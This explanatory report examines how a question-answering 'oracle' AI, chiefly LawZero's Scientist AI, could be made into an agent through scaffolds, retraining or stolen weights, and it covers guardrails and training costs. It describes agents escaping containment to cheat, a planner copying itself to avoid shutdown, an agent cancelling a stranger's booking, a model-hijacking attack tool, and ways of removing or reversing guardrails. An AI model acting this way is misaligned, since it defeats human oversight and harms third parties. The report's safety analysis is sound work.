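# How a question-answering AI could become dangerous by being turned into an agent or stolen

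## What an oracle is and why it is thought safer than an agent

An oracle is an AI system that its developers build only to answer questions. A person asks a question, the system answers, and the person decides what to do with the answer. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. In a search for a new antibiotic, an oracle might estimate how likely a compound is to kill a certain bacterium, while an agent might order the compounds, direct a laboratory robot, read the results and plan the next round of tests. Since at least 2012, some researchers have proposed oracles as a way to get much of the benefit of very capable AI with less of the danger. One difficulty is that other people can turn an oracle into an agent after its developers have finished it.

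How easily they can do so depends on how such systems work. Most are built around a model, a neural network that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts until the outputs score well on some measure. Weights fit in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run and change the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. A scaffold is ordinary software that sends queries to a model, carries out the actions specified in the model's outputs and feeds back the results, without changing the weights.

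Today's chatbots run on large language models. Developers first train these models to continue human-written text, then usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they lead to a higher score, such as a good rating from a human judge.

An oracle is expected to be safer than an agent mainly because a system without any goal has no reason to stay switched on or acquire resources. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to specify a goal so completely that a capable system could not satisfy it in some harmful way. They add that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more resources, so an agent may come to resist shutdown or gather power although no one asked it to. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua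 Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads this work, describes incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

### The proposal of 2012

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, is the standard treatment of the idea. It defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The paper assumes the oracle is a superintelligence, far more capable than any human, and reviews ways people might control it. Some methods restrict what the oracle can do, for example by isolating it physically and limiting how it can deliver its answers. Others try to shape its motivation.

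They concluded that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Its answers affect the world because people read them and act on them, and a system with superhuman powers of persuasion might talk its operators into releasing it. Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that even a system shut inside one computer has some means of influence as long as it exchanges messages with its operators.

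Much of the earlier work was therefore about how to contain a finished superintelligence that might have dangerous aims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes training the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all, which would leave less danger to contain.

### Scientist AI and the three parts of agency

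Their design, Scientist AI, is the main current version of the oracle idea. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it. The design is based on the 2025 paper's division of agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees.

Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and they determine how much it can change the world. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances because of complete paralysis. Internet access provides many affordances. Human hackers achieve a great deal through it, and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

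A system is goal-directed if, all else being equal, it prefers one outcome to another when nothing beforehand favours either. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and is rewarded in training only for accurate probabilities, has no preference between the two. If its developers make one of them count double in training, it acquires a preference. By the same test, a language model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed. Developers usually make it so afterwards, by fine-tuning it to follow instructions and by reinforcement learning from human ratings. This matters for oracles generally because it shows that a model can become goal-directed after it has acquired its knowledge.

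Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system poses the dangers they describe only if it has intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their Scientist AI design keeps intelligence because that makes the system useful. It is meant to remove goal-directedness entirely and to limit affordances severely, since the system can only compute the probability of an answer. Either measure should be enough in principle, but they use both because agency comes in degrees and either measure might be imperfect.

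Much of the safety argument depends on whether an AI can be intelligent without having goals. LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, starts from the claim that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the system would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method for building it falls short in theory and in practice. The post also calls it a philosophically difficult claim that an AI could predict the world while being unable to model itself. The 2026 design addresses this last point more clearly than the earlier one did, because it allows the system to forecast the effects of its own answers and tries to ensure that training gives it no stake in those effects.

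### How the Predictor works

The Predictor is the component that makes forecasts. It estimates P(answer | question), the probability that an answer is true given the question and its context. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The Predictor does not hold a conversation or give advice.

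The number it is supposed to approximate is what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior. In the 2025 account, the system considers many possible theories of how the world works and averages their predictions:

P(answer | question, data) = the sum, over all theories, of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The weight of each theory, P(theory | data), is proportional to how well the theory explains the data multiplied by its prior probability, which is its probability before seeing any data. The prior favours simpler theories because it shrinks exponentially with the length of a theory's description. If it halves with every extra bit, a theory whose description is ten bits longer than another's starts out 1,024 times less probable, and only a much better fit to the data can make up for that.

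Averaging matters for safety because it guards against false confidence. Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, but a drug has a 90 per cent chance of being harmful under one and a 10 per cent chance under the other. The average is 50 per cent, but a network with ordinary training might learn only one of the theories and give that theory's figure. No computer can check every theory, so the Predictor is a neural network that learns to approximate the average, and it can be wrong when data or computing power are short. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call it honest in the restricted sense that its answers depend on the data, the prior and the type of model, and never on their consequences.

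Two features of the training are meant to secure this. The first is how the data is prepared. Human text is full of human aims, and a model that learns to imitate the text may reproduce those aims. So before training, a separate step sorts the data. It labels direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and mathematical proofs as facts, and almost everything else as a record that a certain person wrote certain words at a certain time. For example, "Red is the best color" becomes the fact that somebody wrote that red is the best color. If the words make a claim about the world, the Predictor has to estimate from all the evidence whether the claim is true.

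The other feature, consequence-invariance, is more important for safety. It means that training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. LawZero explains the reason with the example of a player in Brazil's World Cup team who has to forecast the result. The player can be right by predicting defeat and then losing on purpose. A Predictor whose training rewarded forecasts that came true after release would have a similar incentive to make them come true. Its developers must therefore train it on a fixed set of data and score it only on how well it accounts for those data. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, and even choosing between saved versions of the model by how each performed in use. If the developers observe what a prediction led to, they may add the observation to the data for a later training run, as one more fact to explain.

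The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. A guardrail, a check that withholds answers whose estimated risk is too high, depends on these predictions.

### What the safety argument covers

Training selects one Predictor out of an enormous number of possible ones, and it might by accident select a bad one. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its use would cause a specified serious harm with more than a set probability. They consider harms that a single wrong answer would be unlikely to cause. To bring one about, the Predictor would usually have to give falsely low estimates of risk on many questions, all consistent with one another. Such a pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance, and the training contains no signal that would lead towards it. The central theorem of the paper expresses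 this as a bound:

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how far they are from the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the factor by which training might accidentally increase that share. As a made-up example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in ten thousand.

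The inequality is only as informative as the values put into it, and the paper supports those values with arguments, not measurements. The theorem assumes a limit on C, and the reason to believe that assumption is consequence-invariance. Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariance is hard to certify by watching a system's behaviour. They also allow that the network may contain beliefs it never expresses in words, but they argue that such beliefs could do great harm only through the kind of coordinated error that the theorem makes improbable. The step that sorts the data is so far a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. The paper gives reasons to think this way of training would avoid a particular danger, but nobody has yet tested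 it in a large system.

That danger is the emergence of hidden goals inside the Predictor itself, and the argument explicitly covers nothing else. It leaves out deliberate misuse, in which people put an honest Predictor to harmful ends, and the safety of agentic scaffolds that anyone builds on top of the Predictor. It also leaves out honest mistakes from a lack of data or computing power, inputs that attackers craft to mislead the system, and situations in which several Predictors interact.

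Misuse is a serious omission because a system with no stake in outcomes has no reason to prevent harm, just as it has no reason to cause it. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, as LawZero points out, but it has no motive to uphold that principle. It will treat a poisoner's question the same way as a toxicologist's unless something outside the Predictor intervenes.

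The developers already plan to work on agentic scaffolds. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes agentic extensions as part of the organisation's current research, and a summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Bengio lists using the system as a guardrail in the near term and as an agent in the longer term. LawZero intends to keep any agency in separate code that people can inspect, behind a guardrail, but other builders could leave the guardrail out.

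### How the protection can be lost

In this report, "conversion" means turning an oracle into an agent. The concern is capability escalation, in which a model becomes able to do more in the world than it could when its evaluators judged it safe. This can happen without the model becoming more intelligent. Suppose evaluators approve an oracle that can identify weaknesses in computer networks, on the understanding that a security engineer will read each answer. If someone then connects it to a program that tries every weakness it names, the oracle's knowledge hasn't changed, but the combined system can break into networks, so the earlier approval is no longer a good guide to the risk.

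Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a user might turn their Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, perhaps for military or economic purposes. They wrote that technical measures would have to be combined with laws and international treaties. Competition gives even well-meaning developers a motive to turn such a system into an agent.

An oracle can lose its protection by three routes:

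- **A scaffold.** Someone writes a program that asks the model what to do next to reach a goal, and then does it. This restores affordances and supplies a goal from outside, while the weights stay exactly as the developers left them.
- **Retraining.** Someone with access to the weights trains the model further, by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, until it tends to choose actions that achieve a goal. The goal-directedness that the original training was meant to keep out is then in the weights themselves.
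- **A copy in other hands.** Someone steals the weights, or trains another model on the oracle's answers until it has similar abilities. A guardrail that runs as separate software does not come with either kind of copy, and the new holder can add a scaffold or retrain the model without asking its developers.

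## Wrapping an oracle in a program that acts

The easiest way to turn an oracle into an agent is with a scaffold, a program that sends the model questions and carries out the answers. Writing one requires no access to the weights, so anyone who can send the model questions can do it.

### The query loop

Bengio and colleagues described how this might work in 2025, when they listed ways in which a user could misuse their own design. Spelled out, the program repeats four steps:

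1. It gives the model a goal and a description of the situation, and asks what an agent with that goal would do next.
2. It carries out the answer, for example by running a command or sending an email.
3. It adds the result to the description.
4. It asks again, and continues until it reaches the goal or the operator stops it.

Besides affordances and a goal, the loop supplies a memory: the growing description, which can be kept in an ordinary text file. The Predictor has no memory of its own because it treats every query as a fresh start, so identical queries yield the same answer. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a safeguard, since an agent normally needs a lasting record of its goals and situation. But they point out that feeding the model's outputs and new observations into the next query would turn it into an agent.

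A model can be used this way even if it has no preferences of its own. The 2025 paper gives the example of a language model trained only on human text. If the input sets out certain goals, the model outputs a sample of what a person with those goals would presumably have written next. Software can then carry out that text.

Someone could also build such a loop without meaning to create an agent. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help with research in a cycle. It proposes experiments that should distinguish between competing theories, people carry them out, and the results go into the data for the next round. If a laboratory replaces the people with a robot to save time, the cycle becomes a query loop whose goal is to gain information. The paper calls for a guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments, which would matter more once nobody checks each experiment before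 it starts.

### How a predictor becomes a planner

A program that asks what an agent would do gets roughly what the imagined agent would think of. It can often do better by listing possible actions and asking the Predictor how likely each one is to succeed. It then takes the best:

chosen action = the action a with the highest P(goal | history, do(a))

Here "history" is the record of what has happened so far. The notation do(a), from the mathematics of causation, means that someone takes action a, rather than just learning that it happened. For example, people who have just seen a heart surgeon are more likely than others to die within a year, because most of them have heart disease, but sending a heart patient to a surgeon may well lower that patient's risk. A planner needs to predict the effect of sending the patient.

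The Predictor only estimates probabilities. A list of commands or an ordinary language model can supply the candidate actions, and one line of code can pick the one with the highest estimate.

LawZero can't simply train this ability away, because its guardrail depends on answering the same kind of question. To decide whether to release an answer, the guardrail estimates how likely a specified harm would be if the system released it. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require training to give such questions a guaranteed share of the weight. A Predictor that can estimate how an action affects the chance of harm can probably also estimate how it affects the chance of a profit, a cure or a successful break-in.

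Choosing actions this way can bring back the dangers the oracle was designed to avoid. Suppose the goal is to keep a website online for a month. The Predictor estimates a 90 per cent chance of success if the program carries on as before, and 93 per cent if it first copies itself to another server where the administrator can't switch it off. Even if both estimates are unbiased and the Predictor gains nothing from either outcome, the program will copy itself because that option has the higher estimate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking their system for action plans could bring back such risks even if it was trained without rewards.

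*AI SAFETY* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) recounts a small case that ABC News reported from Australia. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the first person on the list, which moved the man up to third. He had not asked for anyone to be removed and told the agent to undo it, but the agent could not restore the reservation. The agent ran on Claude, which is not an oracle, but the formula above would produce the same mistake, because a goal of moving up the list includes nothing about the other people on it.

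### What planning costs

The number of queries depends on how far ahead the program looks. If it queries the oracle once about each of 20 candidate actions at every step of a 50-step task, it needs 20 × 50 = 1,000 queries.

This may not be enough, because whether an action leads to the goal also depends on the steps that follow. The program can let the Predictor guess those steps or search through them itself. A full search three steps ahead covers 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible sequences, which takes 8,000 queries for each decision and 400,000 for the whole task. If queries run one at a time and take a second each, 1,000 queries take about 17 minutes and 400,000 take more than four and a half days. Searching every possible result of each action as well would multiply the number of queries again.

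The number of queries a full search needs is a weak barrier, however, because a program doesn't have to search everything. It could score the 20 first actions and keep the best three, then score the 20 continuations of each and keep the best three of those, then repeat the second step once. That takes 20 + 60 + 60 = 140 queries for each decision, less than 2 per cent of what a full search needs, though it will sometimes miss the best plan. The program can also send many queries at the same time.

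### How errors accumulate

Errors are a greater obstacle than cost. If every step has to succeed and steps fail independently, the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of completing each step. A program that is 99 per cent reliable at each step completes a 50-step task about 61 per cent of the time, and one that is 95 per cent reliable completes it only about 8 per cent of the time.

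Checking and retrying can change this a great deal. The table shows the effect when the program checks the result of each step and retries once if it notices a failure.

| Chance that one attempt at a step succeeds | 50 steps, no retry | One retry, checks catch 80% of failures | One retry, checks catch every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 90% | over 99% |
| 95% | 8% | 55% | 88% |

If a scaffold checks each step perfectly and retries a failed step once, a step that works 95 per cent of the time fails only when both attempts fail, which happens once in 400 cases. So a scaffold can make an unreliable model much more reliable without changing the model, provided that failures are easy to notice. In software they often are, because a program either runs or reports an error, but in a negotiation or a biological experiment a mistake may not show for weeks.

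The figures apply only if a second attempt is possible and has a fresh chance of success, and neither is guaranteed. The gym agent could not undo its cancellation. And since the Predictor gives the same answer to the same question, a program that just repeats its query will repeat its mistake. To avoid this, it has to add the failure to the history or try the next-best action.

Low reliability also gives less protection when an operator can tolerate failed attempts. A program that succeeds in 8 per cent of break-in attempts will probably fail against one particular company, but an operator who tries it on 30 similar targets has about a 92 per cent chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent.

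### Measured effects of scaffolds

A scaffold can get useful actions out of a model that was never trained as an agent. In *ReAct* (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues gave a large language model one or two worked examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. The model alternated between writing down its reasoning and naming an action, and a program returned the result of each action. This method beat systems trained specifically for the tasks by 34 percentage points in a text-based simulation of household tasks and by 10 points in a simulated online shop. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in 2023, put GPT-4 in a similar loop with access to the internet. It attracted a great deal of attention but often got stuck repeating itself.

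The choice of scaffold also matters when evaluators test a model. Suppose a model completes 60 per cent of a set of tasks with one scaffold, and 90 per cent with another that keeps better track of what it has already tried. Evaluators who used only the first would underestimate what the model can do. They would learn little about oracles from the comparison, however, if the developer had already trained the model to act.

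The *ReAct* result is closer to an oracle's case because the model had only learned to continue text. But the tasks were short and simulated, and the model was far weaker than those of 2026. A better experiment would put a current model into the same scaffold before and after its training as an agent, and compare the length of the tasks it could complete. Nobody can yet try this with a full-scale Predictor because none exists.

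### An attack tool that borrows other people's models

Criminals have started to build query loops around models that they neither own nor trained. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* describes a tool that researchers at the security company Symantec discovered in the summer of 2026. The tool searches the internet for AI models that their owners have left open to anyone. It then sends such a model long instructions to find targets, break into them, steal data and install software that earns cryptocurrency. The instructions allow the model up to 100,000 steps without human approval and come with about 74 tools.

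The owner of the exposed model pays for the computing power. The attackers stay anonymous and avoid account bans from AI companies. They also include text meant to keep a commercial model from refusing.

A program of this kind can fail on nearly every target and still make money, because each target is a separate attempt. It therefore doesn't need 100,000 successes in a row. It also doesn't need the model's weights, only a way to send the model queries. Attackers could use an oracle on a badly protected server in the same way, and if its guardrail ran elsewhere, they would get unchecked answers.

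Symantec caught the instructions with a honeypot, a decoy computer that looks like an easy target and records what visitors do. This one posed as an unprotected AI service. A honeypot can show that someone has built a tool and is trying it on strangers' machines, and what they want it to do. But Symantec's decoy executed none of the instructions, so the capture is not evidence that any real model obeyed them or that any attack succeeded. It also doesn't show how common the tool is. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from outside, but most were searches for exposed models and attempts to use stolen passwords or keys. The Symantec researchers believe the tool lowers the skill needed for a broad campaign of break-ins, which is plausible, but they could not test it with the decoy.

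### A guardrail on every answer

LawZero proposes checking each answer before the query loop receives it. In the 2025 version, a second copy of Scientist AI estimates the chance that the answer would violate at least one of several plausible readings of a safety rule. The system also rejects questions whose premises are contradictory or extremely improbable, because the probabilities it computes under such premises can be meaningless. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

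The 2026 paper makes the rule more exact. The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds it:

increase in risk = logit P(harm | context, do(release)) − logit P(harm | context, do(withhold))

The logit of a probability p, also called the log-odds, is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold set by its designers. If the threshold is 1 and an answer would raise the chance of a serious harm from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, the log-odds rise by about 1.6 and the guardrail withholds the answer. If another answer would raise the chance of a different harm from 10 to 11 per cent, the log-odds rise by only 0.11 and the system releases the answer, although it adds 25 times as much probability of harm. The measure is much more sensitive to new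 dangers than to additions to a danger that is already high, so designers would have to set the threshold for the particular harm.

This rule works less well against a query loop, which divides a large project into many small questions. Suppose each of 50 answers raises the log-odds of some harm by 0.1, well below the threshold. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 148. A risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes a risk of about 1.5 per cent, even though the oracle never refuses a question.

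Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. Their safety argument requires the full series of answers to stay within an overall limit, and they say checking the answers one by one does not guarantee this. They suggest giving the system a risk budget for a whole task, but leave the details to later work. The rule also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. This is reasonable for an oracle, but an agent that stops halfway through replacing a hospital's software may leave the hospital worse off. Bengio and colleagues say agents would need a cautious fallback action instead.

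### Keeping the agency in readable code

The other half of LawZero's reply is to confine agency to the scaffold, where people can inspect it. In the arrangement Lu and Bengio describe, the scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while a separate layer of software controls its tools, permissions and network connections. Before any action with serious consequences, the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms. In their example, when the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the weakness, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The system then compares these estimates with fixed limits and can go ahead, request a better plan, consult a person or fall back on a safer option.

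Besides the Predictor, the proposal includes independent checks that the agent has permission to act and has identified the right target. It also includes monitoring through a one-way channel that the agent cannot influence and would find difficult to detect.

An oracle wrapped in a program has an advantage over an agent whose goals are in its weights, because an inspector can read the goal in the code, change it, and check the record of queries to find out why the program chose an action. But the inspector can't tell from the code which plans a search will find. An instruction to choose the action most likely to keep a website online looks harmless, even though the search might find a harmful way to follow it.

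The protection also depends on who runs the system. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and checks every answer there, an outsider's scaffold receives only answers that pass the check. The outsider would have to split a harmful project into questions that each look acceptable, perhaps using several accounts so that the guardrail never checks the whole history together. This makes misuse harder, but a determined person might still manage it.

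Anyone who runs a copy of the weights can remove the guardrail and ignore any rule that the scaffold must use auditable criteria. In a published excerpt from his interview with Wiblin, Bengio concedes that a person who wanted AIs to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail". An operator could even reverse the guardrail's question and ask which action would make a given harm most likely, then choose it. The guardrail therefore protects the public from careless users and from outsiders who have to go through the developer, but not from a hostile operator with a copy.

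### LawZero's plan for agents

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast on global problems, published the full interview with Bengio in 2026. In it, he gives a commercial reason for LawZero's plan to build agents on the Predictor, which is that people want agents and are building them.

His starting point is the same formula as in the query loop with one addition. For each action, the system asks how likely it is that the action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal:

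chosen action = the action a with the highest P(goal and safety | history, do(a))

Suppose action A has a 90 per cent chance of achieving the goal but only a 60 per cent chance of achieving it safely, while the figures for action B are 80 and 78 per cent. The ordinary planner chooses A and the modified one chooses B. An operator could restore the ordinary planner by deleting the words "and safety".

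Wiblin told Bengio that critics thought the oracle was too easy to convert in this way. Bengio agreed that his agent would work much like that, and said the important point was to keep the safety properties. His main worry is a planner trained separately from its guardrail. If the planner is much more capable, it may find actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. He proposes that the Predictor report a confidence level for each of its estimates, so that the system can reject questions on which the Predictor is unreliable. He also proposes using the same model as both planner and guardrail, so that neither is trained to exploit the other's weaknesses.

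Using one model should help, but a search can find the guardrail's mistakes even if no part of the system has learned to look for them. If a program considers 8,000 plans, 2,000 of them dangerous, and the guardrail misjudges one dangerous plan in a thousand, then on average two dangerous plans will pass. If dangerous shortcuts also tend to be the most effective, the program will often choose one of those two. A person who considered only three plans would very rarely encounter such an error. The Predictor's estimate of its own reliability solves this problem only if that estimate is low in precisely the cases where the guardrail is wrong.

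Bengio said in the interview, recorded in April 2026, that the mathematics behind the Predictor could be reused to give an agent the same kind of guarantee. The paper that followed in July leaves safety arguments for agentic scaffolds to later work. Until LawZero publishes such an argument, making its agents as safe as its oracle is a research aim.

### Is a scaffolded oracle as dangerous as a trained agent?

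Critics and defenders of Scientist AI have argued on online forums about how much safety is left once people act on an oracle's answers. The most sceptical position is that none is left, because an oracle is useless unless somebody acts on its answers, and once somebody does, the oracle and user together are as much of an agent as any other system.

Defenders reply that this overlooks what makes an agent dangerous. A capable agent chooses its outputs because they will bring about a certain result, and if people try to prevent that result, it chooses different ones. An oracle's answer depends on what is true. If its users decide to do the opposite of what the answer suggests, the oracle does not change its answer to influence what they do.

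This is a good defence of the oracle on its own, or of one whose answers are read by a person who uses judgement. It does not cover a program that automatically takes the action with the highest estimated chance of success. If people are likely to interfere, an accurate Predictor will give higher estimates to actions that avoid the interference, and the program will choose those actions. The Predictor is still disinterested, but the combined system now selects actions for their results and works around opposition, which is what the defenders consider dangerous. Some of them accept this and say that a scaffold with feedback from the world could in principle be as dangerous as an agent trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks. They worry less about an oracle that writes a plan for people to carry out, since people can read the plan and stop halfway, although others doubt that this makes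 much difference.

The remaining difference matters more for some dangers than for others. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may acquire goals that nobody chose and that nobody can find in its weights. If the Predictor works as intended, a scaffolded version has only the goal in its code, and it stops when someone stops the program, unless the search has already found a way to prevent that. This makes it considerably safer when the operator is honest and careful. It is almost no safer when the operator wants to cause harm, because the operator can write the harmful goal into the code.

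A scaffold can check a model's work and let it try again, but the model has never practised long tasks or learned from failing at them. An operator whose system keeps failing after 20 steps may therefore want to change the model's weights as well.

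## Retraining an oracle to act

A scaffold doesn't change the model, so the system makes the same kinds of mistakes on its thousandth task as on its first. Someone who has the weights can instead train the model to act. A trained agent still needs software to carry out its commands, but it writes the next command directly, whereas a planner built on an unmodified oracle might send 140 queries to choose one. Training can also teach skills that are hard to write into a scaffold, such as knowing when to give up on an approach.

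Developers usually retrain an oracle to act in two stages. They fine-tune the model on trajectories, which are records of how an agent carried out its tasks, and then apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose results a program can check.

### Imitating recorded runs

A trajectory records what an agent saw, what it did and what followed. In a programming task, it might show the agent reading a bug report, opening three files, editing one and running the tests, which pass. Developers collect trajectories from existing agents or human experts and usually discard the failed ones.

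Fine-tuning then trains the model to predict each action from everything that came before it. In mathematical terms, it minimises

loss = − the sum, over all steps, of log P(action | history so far)

A step adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gave the recorded action a probability of 10 per cent, but only 0.1 if the probability was 90 per cent. The total usually leaves out the computer's replies, because the model is meant to learn which actions to take, not to invent their results.

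A model trained to imitate records of successful runs learns little about recovering from its own mistakes, because those records contain few. After an error, it is in a situation the records don't cover, which makes another error more likely.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning lets the model practise:

1. The developers set a task in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where mistakes do no damage.
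2. The model makes several attempts at it, using tools.
3. A program scores each attempt, for example by running the tests that a repaired program should pass.
4. An update to the weights makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in the other attempts less likely.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. A simple version of the method then gives every action in a successful attempt a weight of +0.75 and every action in a failed one a weight of −0.25. Nobody has to work out which actions mattered, because over thousands of tasks useful habits receive more positive weight than negative.

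If all eight attempts fail, each scores the same as the average and the model learns nothing. That happens 92 per cent of the time when the model succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts, but only 17 per cent of the time when it succeeds in 20 per cent. Fine-tuning usually comes first for this reason. An oracle that has never used a tool may fail nearly every task, and fine-tuning on a few thousand recorded runs can raise its success rate enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

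Coding agents show how companies build on this sequence. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of training. Developers at the Chinese company Kuaishou trained a model on software-engineering data mixed with artificial trajectories, fine-tuned it, and then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, the second on agentic tasks. For the next version, they trained separate specialist models in five fields, including terminal use and web search, and merged them into one. According to *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), they ran tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and trained the model to work with different scaffolds. The merged model solved 79.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, against 80.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading commercial model of early 2026.

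*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another coding agent that was also built from a strong general-purpose model, using further pretraining and reinforcement learning. The report's main lesson is to train the agent on tasks that closely resemble those it will do in use.

These cases show how capable an agent a well-equipped company can build. They are weaker evidence of how much the training contributed, because a strong general-purpose model may already program fairly well, and because none of them started from a system built only to answer questions.

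### Training a small part of the weights

An operator doesn't have to adjust every weight. Most weights belong to large tables of numbers called matrices. A low-rank adapter leaves such a matrix W frozen and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

new matrix = W + B × A

If W is an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, it contains 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. The restriction often does little harm, because teaching a model a new habit usually takes a simpler change than teaching it everything it knows.

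Training adapters instead of the whole model mainly saves memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each number it adjusts, so full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion weights takes about 1,120 gigabytes. If the adapters contain 0.4 per cent as many numbers, they need about 4.5 gigabytes, plus 140 for a frozen copy of the model. One server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can therefore handle adapter training, with room for intermediate results, but not full fine-tuning.

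An adapter is also a separate file, which would be about half a gigabyte in this example. The operator can switch the adapter on to use the model as an agent and off to get the original oracle's forecasts.

### What the computing costs

The usual estimate of the computing that training requires, which researchers also use in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), is

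compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (weight) for each token (word or word fragment) the model processes. About two are for producing an output, and about four are for working out how to adjust the weights. Adapters avoid up to a third of these operations, which is much less than they save in memory.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 5,000 trajectories of 20,000 tokens each, 100 million tokens in all. The table compares this fine-tuning with pretraining, the long first stage of training when the model acquires most of its knowledge, and with a hypothetical reinforcement learning programme. The programme has 10,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each and 30,000 tokens per attempt. Each of its tokens takes eight operations per parameter because the model has to generate the token before learning from it.

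| Training of a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on trajectories | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1 to 150,000 |
| Reinforcement learning (example) | 4.8 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 1 to 2,300 |
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 to 1 |

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the fine-tuning takes about 29 chip-hours and costs less than $100. Pretraining at the same rates would cost about $13 million. So a person who obtains an oracle's weights avoids nearly all the computing needed to train an agent from scratch.

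The fine-tuning figure leaves out reinforcement learning, the task environments and the people who know how to do the work. The formula's result is too low even with the second row added. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) points out that a single total doesn't show how developers divide reinforcement learning compute between generating attempts, updating the weights and scoring the results. A larger model also generates fewer attempts within the same budget, because each token takes more compute.

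### What one developer disclosed

The best public figures come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) breaks down the computing used at each stage of training. The 32-billion-parameter base model took 1,120,912 chip-hours. Turning it into a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, took another 96,561. That stage combined reinforcement learning with training on preferred answers, which takes less computing, so reinforcement learning accounted for at most 8 per cent of the chip-hours used to train the final model. The same calculation gives 4 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

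The updates processed about 18.7 billion tokens. By the formula, generating those tokens and learning from them should have taken about 3,300 chip-hours at the chip speed assumed above, but the stage took about 29 times as long. Attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and a model has to write them one token at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently. The chips that updated the weights also sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for new attempts. If the 70-billion-parameter example were equally inefficient, its reinforcement learning would cost about $160,000 instead of the formula's $5,600.

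Reinforcement learning raised Olmo's scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning, compared with the stage before it. Experiments and failed runs used 91 to 93 per cent of the institute's computing for reinforcement learning. If that proportion held for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, its reinforcement learning took 1.1 to 1.4 million chip-hours in total, which would cost $3 million to $4 million at the assumed price. Someone who follows a published recipe could avoid many of the failures.

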